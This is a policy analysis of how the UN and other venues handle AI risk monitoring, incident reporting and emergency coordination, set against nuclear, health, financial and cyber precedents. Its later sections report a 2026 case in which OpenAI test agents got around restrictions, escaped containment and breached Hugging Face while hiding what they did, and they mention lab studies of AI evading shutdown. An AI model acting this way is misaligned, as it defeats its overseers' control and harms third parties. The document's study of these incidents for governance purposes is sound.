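The Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, supports a UN role because most of its members take part in no other international AI initiative. The UN AI Advisory Body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the initiatives it examined. They include 48 of 54 African states and 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Before the February vote, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the bloc and China, called for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" and regretted that anyone had asked for a vote.

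The bloc also puts building AI capacity ahead of controlling AI. Most advanced chips, computing power and AI skills are in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). In consultations before the first Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first, according to Brookings. African leaders have also worked to widen access. In July 2026, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a commission that gives priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Its members include Nigeria, Namibia and Togo.

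A good safety argument supports this order. In the imagined blackout near Mombasa, the engineer had to work out that an AI agent had falsified its maintenance records. A utility without such an engineer would not know it had anything to report, and a ministry without specialists could not use a warning from abroad, so reporting rules would mostly help countries that already have experts.

Countries that cannot test AI models themselves have the most to gain from other people's warnings, and a shared list of incidents costs far less than a data centre. The South Centre's welcome for early warning in 2024 is consistent with this. Capacity-building and risk monitoring are therefore compatible, but they compete for attention. In February, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which would take up some of the time its 40 volunteers could spend on risks.

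Sovereignty also complicates agreement. CSIS found that many governments in the global South emphasised sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel when they discussed the new bodies. Such a government might welcome a UN warning about an American model but still refuse to let a UN investigator into its own power company.

### The European Union

EU members want a UN panel that governments cannot steer. In February, Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea, and called on the panel's members to uphold its "scientific excellence and independence". Spain and Costa Rica had jointly led the negotiations, and Spain's delegate argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone.

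For monitoring, this implies support for a panel that can publish unwelcome findings. For incidents, the EU already has its AI Act, which includes duties on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, noted these duties when it contrasted the Act with America's voluntary approach. The EU needs the UN less than Kenya does because it can demand reports from any company that wants to sell such a model in Europe. It would gain from a common definition of an incident, which would let companies send the same facts to several regulators, but European officials can pursue one outside the UN.

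### The United Kingdom and the Manchester Compact

Britain has come closest to asking for international incident reporting, but not at the UN. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

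- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and "quick to report incidents".
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham acted because he thought AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

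The G20 is a sensible choice for a government that wants the United States and China in the same small forum. It also created the Financial Stability Board, the existing body closest to the advisory body's 2023 model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker between the powers. The drawback is that most African states would have no seat of their own, though the African Union is a member. Because the G20 works by consensus, Burnham would also need agreement from the United States, which has rejected global governance of AI outright.

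The announcement does not specify what counts as an incident, who receives the report or how soon. Britain is more specific in a domestic cyber security bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The four guardrails also include no joint emergency response. Stepping in when AI goes wrong could mean that a company's engineer intervenes, which is useful but involves no other country.

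Britain still engages with the UN. In February its delegate urged the panel to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. A government is less likely to dismiss a warning if it knows beforehand how the panel reaches its conclusions.

### Russia

Russia has said less about AI at the UN than the others. It joined WAICO as a founding member, so it does not object to every international organisation for AI. But when leaders met in September 2024 to adopt the Pact for the Future, Russia tried to amend it at the last minute with support from Belarus, North Korea and others, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. The amendment would have affirmed that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

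That principle would allow a panel that summarises research, but it would count heavily against inspectors, compulsory reports and any foreign authority to switch off equipment in Russia. However, the amendment concerned the UN's work in general, so it is indirect evidence of Russia's view of an AI agency.

### Objections to the task and objections to the UN

Most of these governments accept some version of risk monitoring. The United States evaluates models in its own testing centre, and the EU does so by law. Participants at the Brookings meeting said that China's AI law uses risk categories that also appear in international safety reports. The United States objects mainly to the institution. Its 2025 statement also rejected control by "other global bodies", so moving an AI agency from the UN to another international organisation would not resolve the objection.

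Incident reporting has met little open opposition at the UN because hardly anyone has proposed it there since 2024. Governments' disagreement is clearer in their own approaches. Britain would ask companies to report incidents, the EU requires them to, and the United States leaves them to report mainly to their own boards. A UN register could in theory accept information from all three, since none of these arrangements forbids governments from sharing what they learn.

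Emergency coordination divides governments more deeply, because someone would have to give orders. The Security Council is the UN organ that can bind every member state, and it acts on threats to peace. But the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found states divided in 2025 over whether the council should have any role in AI. Any of the council's five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, could also veto a decision about its own companies.

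### Other venues for incident information

Governments have divided this work among several smaller venues. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a system for classifying AI incidents. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a framework in which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks, and speakers at Brookings described an updated version that draws on more sources of data. The network of AI safety institutes, which began in 2024, compares methods of testing models.

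| Venue | What it covers | Main limit for incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | A shared taxonomy of incidents | Governments and companies choose whether to use it |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Developers' reports on their own risk management | It describes routine practice more than particular accidents |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared methods of testing | It concentrates on models, not on receiving accident reports |
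| G20, if it agrees the Manchester Compact | Openness about risks and quick incident reports | No agreed definition, deadline or recipient |
| White House accord | Controls and audits at six American companies | No duty to inform other governments |
| EU AI Act | Compulsory incident reports on the most powerful models | It depends on European law and access to the European market |

These venues have moved faster than the UN. A UN register would need categories, which the OECD's taxonomy could supply, and facts from companies, which the EU can compel them to provide. In the United States, California's SB 53 provides for public reporting on four categories of risk, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to participants at the Brookings meeting. The participants warned that nobody will be able to compare results if reporting systems use different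 methods.

A country outside these groups gets little from them. If a European regulator receives a report about a model that is also running in Kenya, Kenya is not automatically warned, and the regulator may have to protect the company's confidential information. The UN could be most useful in passing on warnings to countries that belong to no other arrangement.

None of the venues in the table runs a joint emergency response. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI policy, reported from a conference in Athens that definitions of AI incidents were inconsistent, that people detected incidents too late, and that response capacity "exists on paper only". At least for emergencies, this weakens the US argument in 2024 that established processes could handle the work.

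### How little appetite governments had

The advisory body believed that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and the best direct evidence for this is the Biden administration's message. The message came from the largest contributor to the UN's budget while the experts were consulting. But the administration also called panels and funds premature, and the experts still recommended one of each. They were prepared to go beyond what Washington wanted when they thought other governments would support them, so American reluctance alone cannot explain why they did not recommend an agency.

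Less than two years after the final report, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found WAICO, a new organisation with a council, a secretariat and annual dues. The signatories may expect China to bear much of the cost, and signing commits them to less than ratifying would, but their decision to sign still counts against the general claim that governments have no appetite for a new organisation.

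Help with technology probably attracted them, since it makes up most of WAICO's functions. The advisory body's judgement is much better supported for the harder functions. Just Security recorded that world leaders spoke at the UN in September 2024 about the importance of global AI governance, including against existential threats. But none of the Group of 77, China or the EU asked for compulsory reports or an emergency team at the February 2026 meeting, and Britain took its proposal on incidents to the G20.

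American politics also changed what a modest proposal could achieve. In 2024 the experts could hope that nearly everyone would accept a panel and a small office. In February 2026 the United States voted against a panel that had no power to inspect, issue orders or even recommend policy. Starting small won 117 votes, including those of American allies that might have opposed an agency, but it did not win the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

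## Whether a treaty must come first

In paragraph 50 of its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body reported the view that states must accept treaty obligations before any institution can take on the "harder" tasks. It listed eight of these together: monitoring, verification, reporting, compliance, accountability, stabilization, response and enforcement. The United States is unlikely to sign a UN treaty on AI accidents soon, since it voted against a UN panel that only reviews research. If all eight tasks need a treaty, then, the UN can do little about AI incidents for years, but if only some do, it could start on the others now.

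### The argument for a treaty

Governments seldom volunteer bad news about themselves. In 1985 the IAEA issued guidelines on what a state should tell its neighbours after a release of radiation, but they were voluntary and carried no penalty for states that ignored them. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later.

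A binding duty to report accidents gives governments a stronger reason not to hide them, because hiding one would break a commitment. A government that reports an accident can expect its rivals to report theirs. Officials who want to speak up can cite the rule instead of having to persuade a minister that honesty is wise. Inspectors also need a state's consent before they can enter.

AI adds a further difficulty because companies hold most of the facts and a UN body has no authority over them. A company that voluntarily shares its files may also breach contracts with customers or be sued. In a treaty, each government could promise to pass a law that requires companies to report incidents and protects them when they do. Without such laws, a UN incident desk might receive little beyond reports of accidents that newspapers had already covered.

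This is a serious argument, but it assumes that somebody always wants to hide the useful reports. In the hypothetical blackout near Mombasa, the Kenyan government was willing to report but had nobody to report to.

### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Five existing arrangements allow a rough test of the claim. Two rest on binding rules and three do not.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What states report | How fast |
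|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Treaty | Accidents whose radiation could endanger another state | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
| International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 | Binding rules adopted under the WHO's founding treaty | Events that may be an international health emergency | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| Financial Stability Board, 2009 | A charter that creates no legal duties | The state of their financial rules, in peer reviews | Periodically |
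| Financial Action Task Force (FATF), 1989 | A decision by the G7 | How well their laws against money laundering work | Periodically |
| UN directory of cyber contacts, 2024 | A consensus report, welcomed by the General Assembly | Names of contacts; they may share incidents if they wish | 24 hours to answer a test message |

Governments adopted the nuclear convention on 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and it entered into force a month later, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Entry into force required the consent of only three states, and the United Nations Treaty Series (1986) shows that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented on the first day. The convention now has 136 parties, four of them international organisations. So a treaty need not take a decade, although this one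 followed a disaster that had frightened people across Europe, and its drafters could start from the 1985 guidelines.

The duty is also fairly precise. A state must tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened and when. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2019) lists the activities covered, down to the use of radioactive material in hospitals and in the power supplies of spacecraft. It would be much harder to list every use of AI that could cause an accident abroad.

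Compliance is difficult to judge because serious releases across borders are rare, but one case is discouraging. In the autumn of 2017, measuring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied there had been an accident at its nuclear plant there, and no government has accepted responsibility. Other countries learned of the release from their own measurements, because no government reported it under the treaty.

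The health rules have a mixed record too. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice that local authorities had posted online. It asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January, although the Regulations allow only 24 hours for a first reply. A legal duty to report also does little when a health ministry has no laboratory to identify a disease. Other states have failed to report outbreaks because they could not detect them, and most states missed a 2012 deadline for building the disease surveillance that the Regulations require.

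The part of the WHO's history most relevant to paragraph 50 is its response to the lung disease SARS in 2003, before it had these rules. The old regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, but the WHO issued a global alert and advised travellers to postpone trips to some of the affected places. When governments revised the Regulations two years later, they included the WHO's practice of acting on unofficial reports.

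Both the IAEA and the WHO started this work before states accepted their present duties, the IAEA by publishing guidelines and the WHO by sending out warnings. Each agency already had a founding treaty and a professional staff, as a supporter of the treaty-first view could fairly point out. The UN Secretariat also has a professional staff and works under a founding treaty, the UN Charter.

### Money laundering and financial crises

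The advisory body itself supplied evidence against the claim. Later in the final report, it praised the Financial Stability Board and the FATF for managing risks "without recourse to treaties" and credited such bodies with "effective market-based enforcement mechanisms".

The FATF works mainly by embarrassing governments. Officials from other member countries examine a government's laws against money laundering, grade them and publish the result. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public list, and foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, which costs the countries money. When governments became worried about the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes, the FATF could extend its standards to cover both without amending a treaty.

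The results are uneven. The FATF's own 2022 review found that countries had put most of its standards into law but often applied them poorly. The Financial Stability Board has less power over its members. The European Union, Britain and the United States have each postponed parts of the latest international rules on bank capital, and the board could do little but report the delays.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Egmont Group both depend on national law. A bank that notices a suspicious payment must report it to an agency in its own country, and the country can fine it for failing to do so. The agencies then exchange information through the Egmont Group, an international network that is not based on a treaty. Governments follow the FATF's recommendations voluntarily, but banks must obey the laws passed to implement them.

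This case is the closest of the five to AI, because private companies hold the facts. It suggests that full incident reporting needs binding law first, but that national law can be enough. Europe and California already have reporting rules for powerful AI models, and other governments could write similar ones around a shared definition. Finance has partly done this. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a common format for financial firms to report cyber attacks and other breakdowns to their regulators.

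The comparison is weaker when it comes to putting pressure on countries. A public list works on countries that depend on foreign banks, and these countries tend to be smaller or poorer. An AI version would have to influence the United States and China, and few of their customers could easily switch to models from elsewhere.

Neither financial body manages emergencies. When the bank Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival over a weekend. They talked to foreign regulators but made the decisions themselves under Swiss law.

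### The UN's list of cyber contacts

The UN already keeps a contact list of the kind the advisory body left out of its plans for an AI office. In the directory of cyber contacts, each state can name diplomats and technical specialists for other states to call about a cyber incident, including one that affects critical infrastructure. A working group open to all member states agreed to create it in 2022, and the General Assembly welcomed it the following year, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). (UNIDIR is the UN's institute for disarmament research.)

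*Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea of the directory to a UN expert report of 2013. The directory is a voluntary list of names, yet governments took 11 years to open it, in May 2024. They agreed on a nuclear treaty within five months of Chernobyl. Urgency seems to affect how quickly governments set up such arrangements more than legal form does.

At the directory's launch, 92 states had named a contact. Digital Watch reported that by early 2025 it listed 116 states and nearly 300 people. UNIDIR's *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* suggests that some of the 77 UN members not listed did not know about it or lacked the staff to take part. A treaty would not solve either problem.

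The UN tests the list by emailing everyone on it and asking for a reply within 24 hours. It ran the first test in June 2024 and another that December, which a UN official described as successful. In March 2025, three UN bodies ran a simulated incident. Such tests are useful because contact details go out of date. UNIDIR (2023) studied how other organisations run their contact directories. It advised them to ask states for updates regularly and found that only a few sent test messages.

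A reply to a test shows only that someone reads the messages, not that they can find the right engineer outside working hours or speak for their government. Dominioni's history describes the tests and the simulation but no real incident in which a state used the directory.

Governments discussed this in July 2026 at the first full session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security. Argentina's delegate said that success would require states to trust the directory enough to use it in earnest, as well as connection tests, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Vanuatu supported the directory but said that the same few officials must also answer a separate network under the UN cybercrime convention, regional networks and direct calls between technical teams. It asked for clear guidance on what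 each channel is for. Australia wanted states to keep their requests proportionate so that they do not overwhelm small governments.

Wealthier states seem to regard the list as a backup. In the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the EU called it useful where a state has no other contacts and warned against letting it replace existing ones. Tonga said that after an attack on its health system in 2025, help came quickly through partners it already knew. An AI contact list would therefore probably matter most to countries with few such partners.

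The session also bears on the treaty question, because states that cannot agree on binding cyber rules still share a contact directory. The US delegate said that Washington "will not support language suggesting new binding obligations are required", while Algeria asked for a binding instrument and Nicaragua wanted to keep the possibility open, according to the United Nations transcript of the previous day's meeting. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that favours a treaty, reports that Russia also wants binding agreements but asked for a better directory and proposed cyber exercises under the UN. Cuba called for binding rules too, but has still named its contacts.

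Dominioni also reports that early proposals for tests and exercises attracted little support, but governments accepted them once the directory existed and they could help make it work. This favours starting with something small, but there were limits to what governments would add. They gave little support to compulsory message templates, openness about their cyber capabilities or a council to decide who was behind an attack. Some also objected to a platform for sharing information in real time. After more than a decade of talks, nobody has to report a cyber incident through the directory.

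### Which tasks need binding law

The precedents point to different answers for different tasks, which paragraph 50 does not separate.

| Task | Does it need binding law? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a list of contacts | No | States can name people voluntarily, as they do for cyber incidents |
| Convening a call | No | Anyone can issue an invitation, and states can decline it |
| Receiving voluntary reports | No, though national law may have to protect those who report | The report is the sender's choice, but it may contain secrets |
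| Issuing warnings | No, if the information is public or volunteered | The WHO did it in 2003 |
| Requiring reports | Yes | National law can bind companies, and an international agreement can bind states |
| Inspecting | Yes, unless the owner agrees | An inspector needs access to private premises and files |
| Ordering a halt | Yes | Someone must have authority over the owner of the machines |

Risk monitoring is the easiest function to start without a treaty, and the Scientific Panel already does the simplest part of it. Monitoring inside a company does not always require a treaty either, since the developers that let the US testing centre evaluate their models could in principle make a similar agreement with an international body. But a company can withdraw from such an agreement when the results become awkward, so voluntary monitoring is a poor way to check on a developer that has something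 to hide.

A voluntary incident reporting system would catch some accidents and miss others. Victims, governments that want help, and companies whose failures are already public all have a reason to report. A UN desk could start collecting these reports now if member states gave it staff. It would learn less about near misses inside companies, and would need to disclose that gap in its statistics. Otherwise a country with good reporting would look more dangerous than a secretive one.

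Emergency coordination has the sharpest divide between what needs a treaty and what doesn't. Officials can exchange phone numbers, rehearse and hold a call without any new law, but nobody at the UN could then order a data centre to shut down. A treaty might not change that as much as its supporters hope. The WHO has binding rules and still only recommends measures, and states would be even more reluctant to hand over control of their computers.

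The UN Security Council can also bind states without a new treaty. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws against helping terrorists and other private groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. It could require laws on AI incidents in the same way, unless a permanent member vetoed the decision.

In the Mombasa case, Kenya could ask to use the cyber directory today if the other countries had named contacts. A faulty update from a well-meaning company may not count as a cyber incident, and some governments have asked the cyber forum not to duplicate the UN's work on AI, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). But Kenya would break no rule by calling, and it could warn Chile and Poland within the hour. It could not make the Canadian company open its records, which would require Canadian law, or switch off the copy in Poland, which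 would require Polish law or the utility's consent.

The company's central role is also the main way AI differs from the older precedents. Radiation drifts across borders, where neighbouring states can measure it, and patients turn up in hospitals even if a ministry does not admit to an outbreak, so outsiders can often detect an event that a state does not report. The clearest traces of a fault in an AI model may be in logs on the developer's own servers, while the damage abroad may look like a software bug or chance. This makes voluntary reporting less reliable for AI than for radiation or disease, and strengthens the case for making reporting compulsory.

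A duty on states alone would also achieve little, because a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. Foreign officials cannot easily approach the companies directly, either. When some states proposed that companies should have their own contact points for cyber incidents, China and the United States were among those that reacted cautiously, according to Dominioni. Most of the leading AI developers are based in those two countries.

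## Whether a panel and a dialogue are enough: the evidence of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and found limited damage.

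The breach is a fair test of the UN's light design because the panel and the dialogue were already running. The panel published its first report on 1 July, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face within days of that meeting.

### Who knew what, and when

The problems began earlier at OpenAI, where agents in cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions between May and July, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of its brief on the incident. OpenAI acknowledged missing several warning signs in a technical report, which Axios covered in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

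Accounts differ on when the attack on Hugging Face started. Fortune (2026) dates it from 9 to 13 July, while the OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dates it from 11 to 13 July. Tom's Hardware reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

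Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had breached the company's security. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware of its own involvement. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of its involvement to 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

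Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, reported that OpenAI noticed the breach only after someone had alerted the FBI. None of these accounts mentions a warning to another government or to a UN body. Officials may have passed one on privately, but a ministry outside the United States that relied on public sources would have learned of the attack three days after it ended and of its origin five days later.

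| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in OpenAI's training and tests begin to get around restrictions |
| 1 July | The panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July | Governments and others hold the first Global Dialogue in Geneva |
| 9 or 11 July | The agents begin their attack on Hugging Face |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
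| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 25 July | The OECD's incident monitor records the breach |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a fuller technical report |
| 21 September | The panel publishes a thematic brief on the incident |

The panel's brief came 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 62 days after OpenAI's. OpenAI did not publish its fuller report until 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The panel's members are volunteers, and they had spent three months on the preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Sixty-seven days is quick for a scientific assessment by such a group, but too slow to help anyone stop an attack that lasts two to four days.

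### What the UN did, and what more could have helped

The UN carried out only one of the three activities in function 6, risk monitoring, and did so after the incident. The panel studied what had gone wrong and explained it to governments. No UN body received a report of the incident, as far as the published accounts show, and none coordinated a response.

The OECD came closest to keeping an international record. Its monitor classified the breach as an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, rather than a hazard. But the summary is AI-generated, and the monitor works from news articles, so it could log the breach only after journalists had written about it. It would not have picked up the warning signs that OpenAI overlooked in the preceding weeks.

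An international emergency team would probably have achieved little here. The attack was over before the public knew of it, and the victim had the skills to end it. The advisory body's "off-switches" depend on somebody knowing which system to switch off, and OpenAI, which could have stopped its own agents at any time, did not know that it needed to.

Better reporting might have helped more. From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face had a description of an attacker it couldn't name, and OpenAI, which had the attacker, didn't have that description of the attack. A desk that received reports from both companies could have matched them sooner. Both companies have offices in the United States, so an American agency could have run that desk. The case for a UN desk is stronger when the victim is a hospital in a country that has no AI developers and no easy way to reach one.

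Even compulsory reporting can cover only the warning signs a company notices. Axios described OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. A duty to report near misses could expose the signs that staff noticed and did not act on, but a company would first need its own monitoring to detect the others.

The advisory body's 2024 proposal for voluntary incident sharing would not have changed much. It covered only incidents that strain state agencies, and one company contained this breach largely by itself. Even if the US government had chosen to share the incident, it would have had to wait ten months for the next meeting.

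### What the panel concluded before the breach

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described much of the problem two weeks before anyone outside the two companies and law enforcement knew of an example. The panel wrote that AI developers design most safety tests themselves and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel also found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that evidence of disobedience was accumulating.

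While the panel was finishing this text, agents at OpenAI were already getting around their restrictions, but the panel had no right to be told. It cited laboratory studies in which AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, because those were what researchers had published. The panel was right about the general danger, but it could not see what was happening at OpenAI, which is the weakness of a mandate that covers only existing research.

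The panel treated incident reporting as part of monitoring. It wanted what it called continuous measurement, which means tracking how an AI system behaves after release through customer usage data, what users say about it and incident reports. It noted that the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep independent incident databases. It wrote that expanding such databases would follow established practice in other industries where mistakes have serious consequences.

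The panel also warned that AI agents make reporting harder because an agent can cause harm when no identifiable person is in control. It therefore wanted reporting rules to cover attribution (whose agent it was) and operational control (who could have stopped it). On 16 July, Hugging Face could not answer either question.

The panel was more cautious about international arrangements. It wrote that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could reduce risks, and it judged the existing venues for talks among developers, governments and scientists to be "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It called a UN platform "one promising option" for holding such talks continuously, but this platform would not take incident reports.

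### The brief on the breach

The preliminary report also listed subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety, the courts and financial markets. Loss of control over AI agents was not listed, but the panel had allowed for other pressing issues and produced a brief on it within weeks of the breach. The General Assembly's wording of the panel's mandate could have meant that a brief must wait for the annual report. The panel settled that doubt by publishing this one separately, as an "advance unedited version", in time for world leaders' yearly gathering in New York.

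The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. In the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

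The panel drew two lessons. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

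The panel's most useful finding for function 6 is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The advisory body made this argument for pooling reports in 2023, by analogy with central banks, and the panel could now support it with a case. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". At the UN, that phrase usually means that a threat to one state concerns all of them, which is the basis of the Security Council's powers. The panel's wording was tentative, and its mandate does not allow it to go further. It presented the ways aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle incidents as options for governments, but recommended none of them.

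The brief also depended on companies' goodwill, a dependence the panel had complained about in July. Its sources on the incident were disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If OpenAI had published only two paragraphs and turned METR away, the panel could have done nothing about it.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had misread the event. In their view, it had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and pushed aside the proven remedy of holding companies liable. They also questioned why the panel had picked this incident first, and called the panel opaque. Dignum had been a member of the advisory body, so the criticism did not come from someone hostile to a UN role.

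The panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, so the criticism is somewhat too strong. But the emphasis matters, because if the breach was mainly negligence, national courts and regulators can deal with most of it and the UN has little to add. If the main cause was how developers train agents, any developer anywhere could have the same problem, and other countries have more reason to want early warning. Either way, investigators would need the company's records, which the panel has no power to request.

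### Whether the first Dialogue dealt with incidents

The first Global Dialogue ended before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the participants could not have discussed it. A few discussed incidents in general.

The United Nations had combined safety and the compatibility of national rules into one theme. The session on it lasted just under three hours, and the moderator of the first panel gave each speaker three minutes, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*). Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the session, made the most concrete proposal. She wanted governments to make progress before the 2027 Dialogue on "interoperable incident reporting", along with shared terms, comparable risk categories and consistent documentation. Each country would keep its own rules, but its officials could read reports from other countries.

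She also asked for AI agents to have verifiable identities, so that people can trace who sent an agent and withdraw its permissions. That might have helped Hugging Face find the culprit sooner, although an agent that has broken out of its limits may not present its identity.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an IT company that has to follow many countries' rules at once, said his company had tried to match different sets of AI rules with the help of an AI model. It found that "transparency" in one international standard means that a developer can explain the model, while in the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. He argued that an agreed list of terms would not solve this, because the differences lie two or three levels further down. The same would apply to "incident", so two countries could both require companies to report serious incidents and still receive quite different reports.

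Other participants focused on capacity. According to eTrade for all, panellists said that developing countries need help with incident reporting. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least discussed AI divides. One speaker on the second day went furthest, calling for a pathway towards an AI governance agency, with some "quick wins" on the way, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

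Little of this reached the official outcome. The co-chairs' summary, which appeared about two months later, identifies four areas of emerging agreement, as listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI has great promise as well as wide-ranging risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires sustained investment.
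- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four areas concerns incidents or emergencies. Civil society groups had also asked for the summary to include "red lines", such as bans on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that enhances biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four areas don't include these red lines either.

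The Dialogue succeeded as a gathering. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Most of those countries belong to no other international AI initiative, so for many it was the first such meeting at which they were represented.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a review of the participants' statements by three legal scholars in *EJIL: Talk!*, found that many participants wanted some coordination of rules, but that the statements offered "very little" on a forum to keep AI from endangering peace or security. The only recurring theme it found that could lead to commitments was access to the technology, together with the ability to govern it. That matches the preference of the Group of 77 and suggests that the Dialogue will not turn to incident reporting on its own.

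The subject got more attention at a smaller meeting that summer, the G7 talks that France hosted. Brookings lists incident sharing among the main AI topics there. France also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

### Whether AI has crossed the advisory body's thresholds

In 2024 the advisory body suggested three possible thresholds for starting a formal process towards a stronger institution: the prospect of AI that humans cannot control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace, and signs of superintelligence. The evidence of 2026 is relevant to all three.

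The argument about control is the closest. A supporter of an agency can point out that the threshold requires only a prospect of losing control. OpenAI meant to contain its agents and failed, and the UN's own panel has found no assurance that humans can reliably keep control even today. One specialist interviewed by Scientific American expected people to look back on the breach as "an inflection point in AI safety". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counted the breach as documented evidence that warning patterns for loss of control are now occurring in practice.

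A sceptic can reply that humans did regain control, within days and with ordinary methods. Hugging Face lost several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. Better security might have prevented the incident. The advisory body's members must also have had something more definite in mind than the absence of a guarantee, because nobody could offer a guarantee in 2024 either, and AI would already have crossed the threshold when they wrote it.

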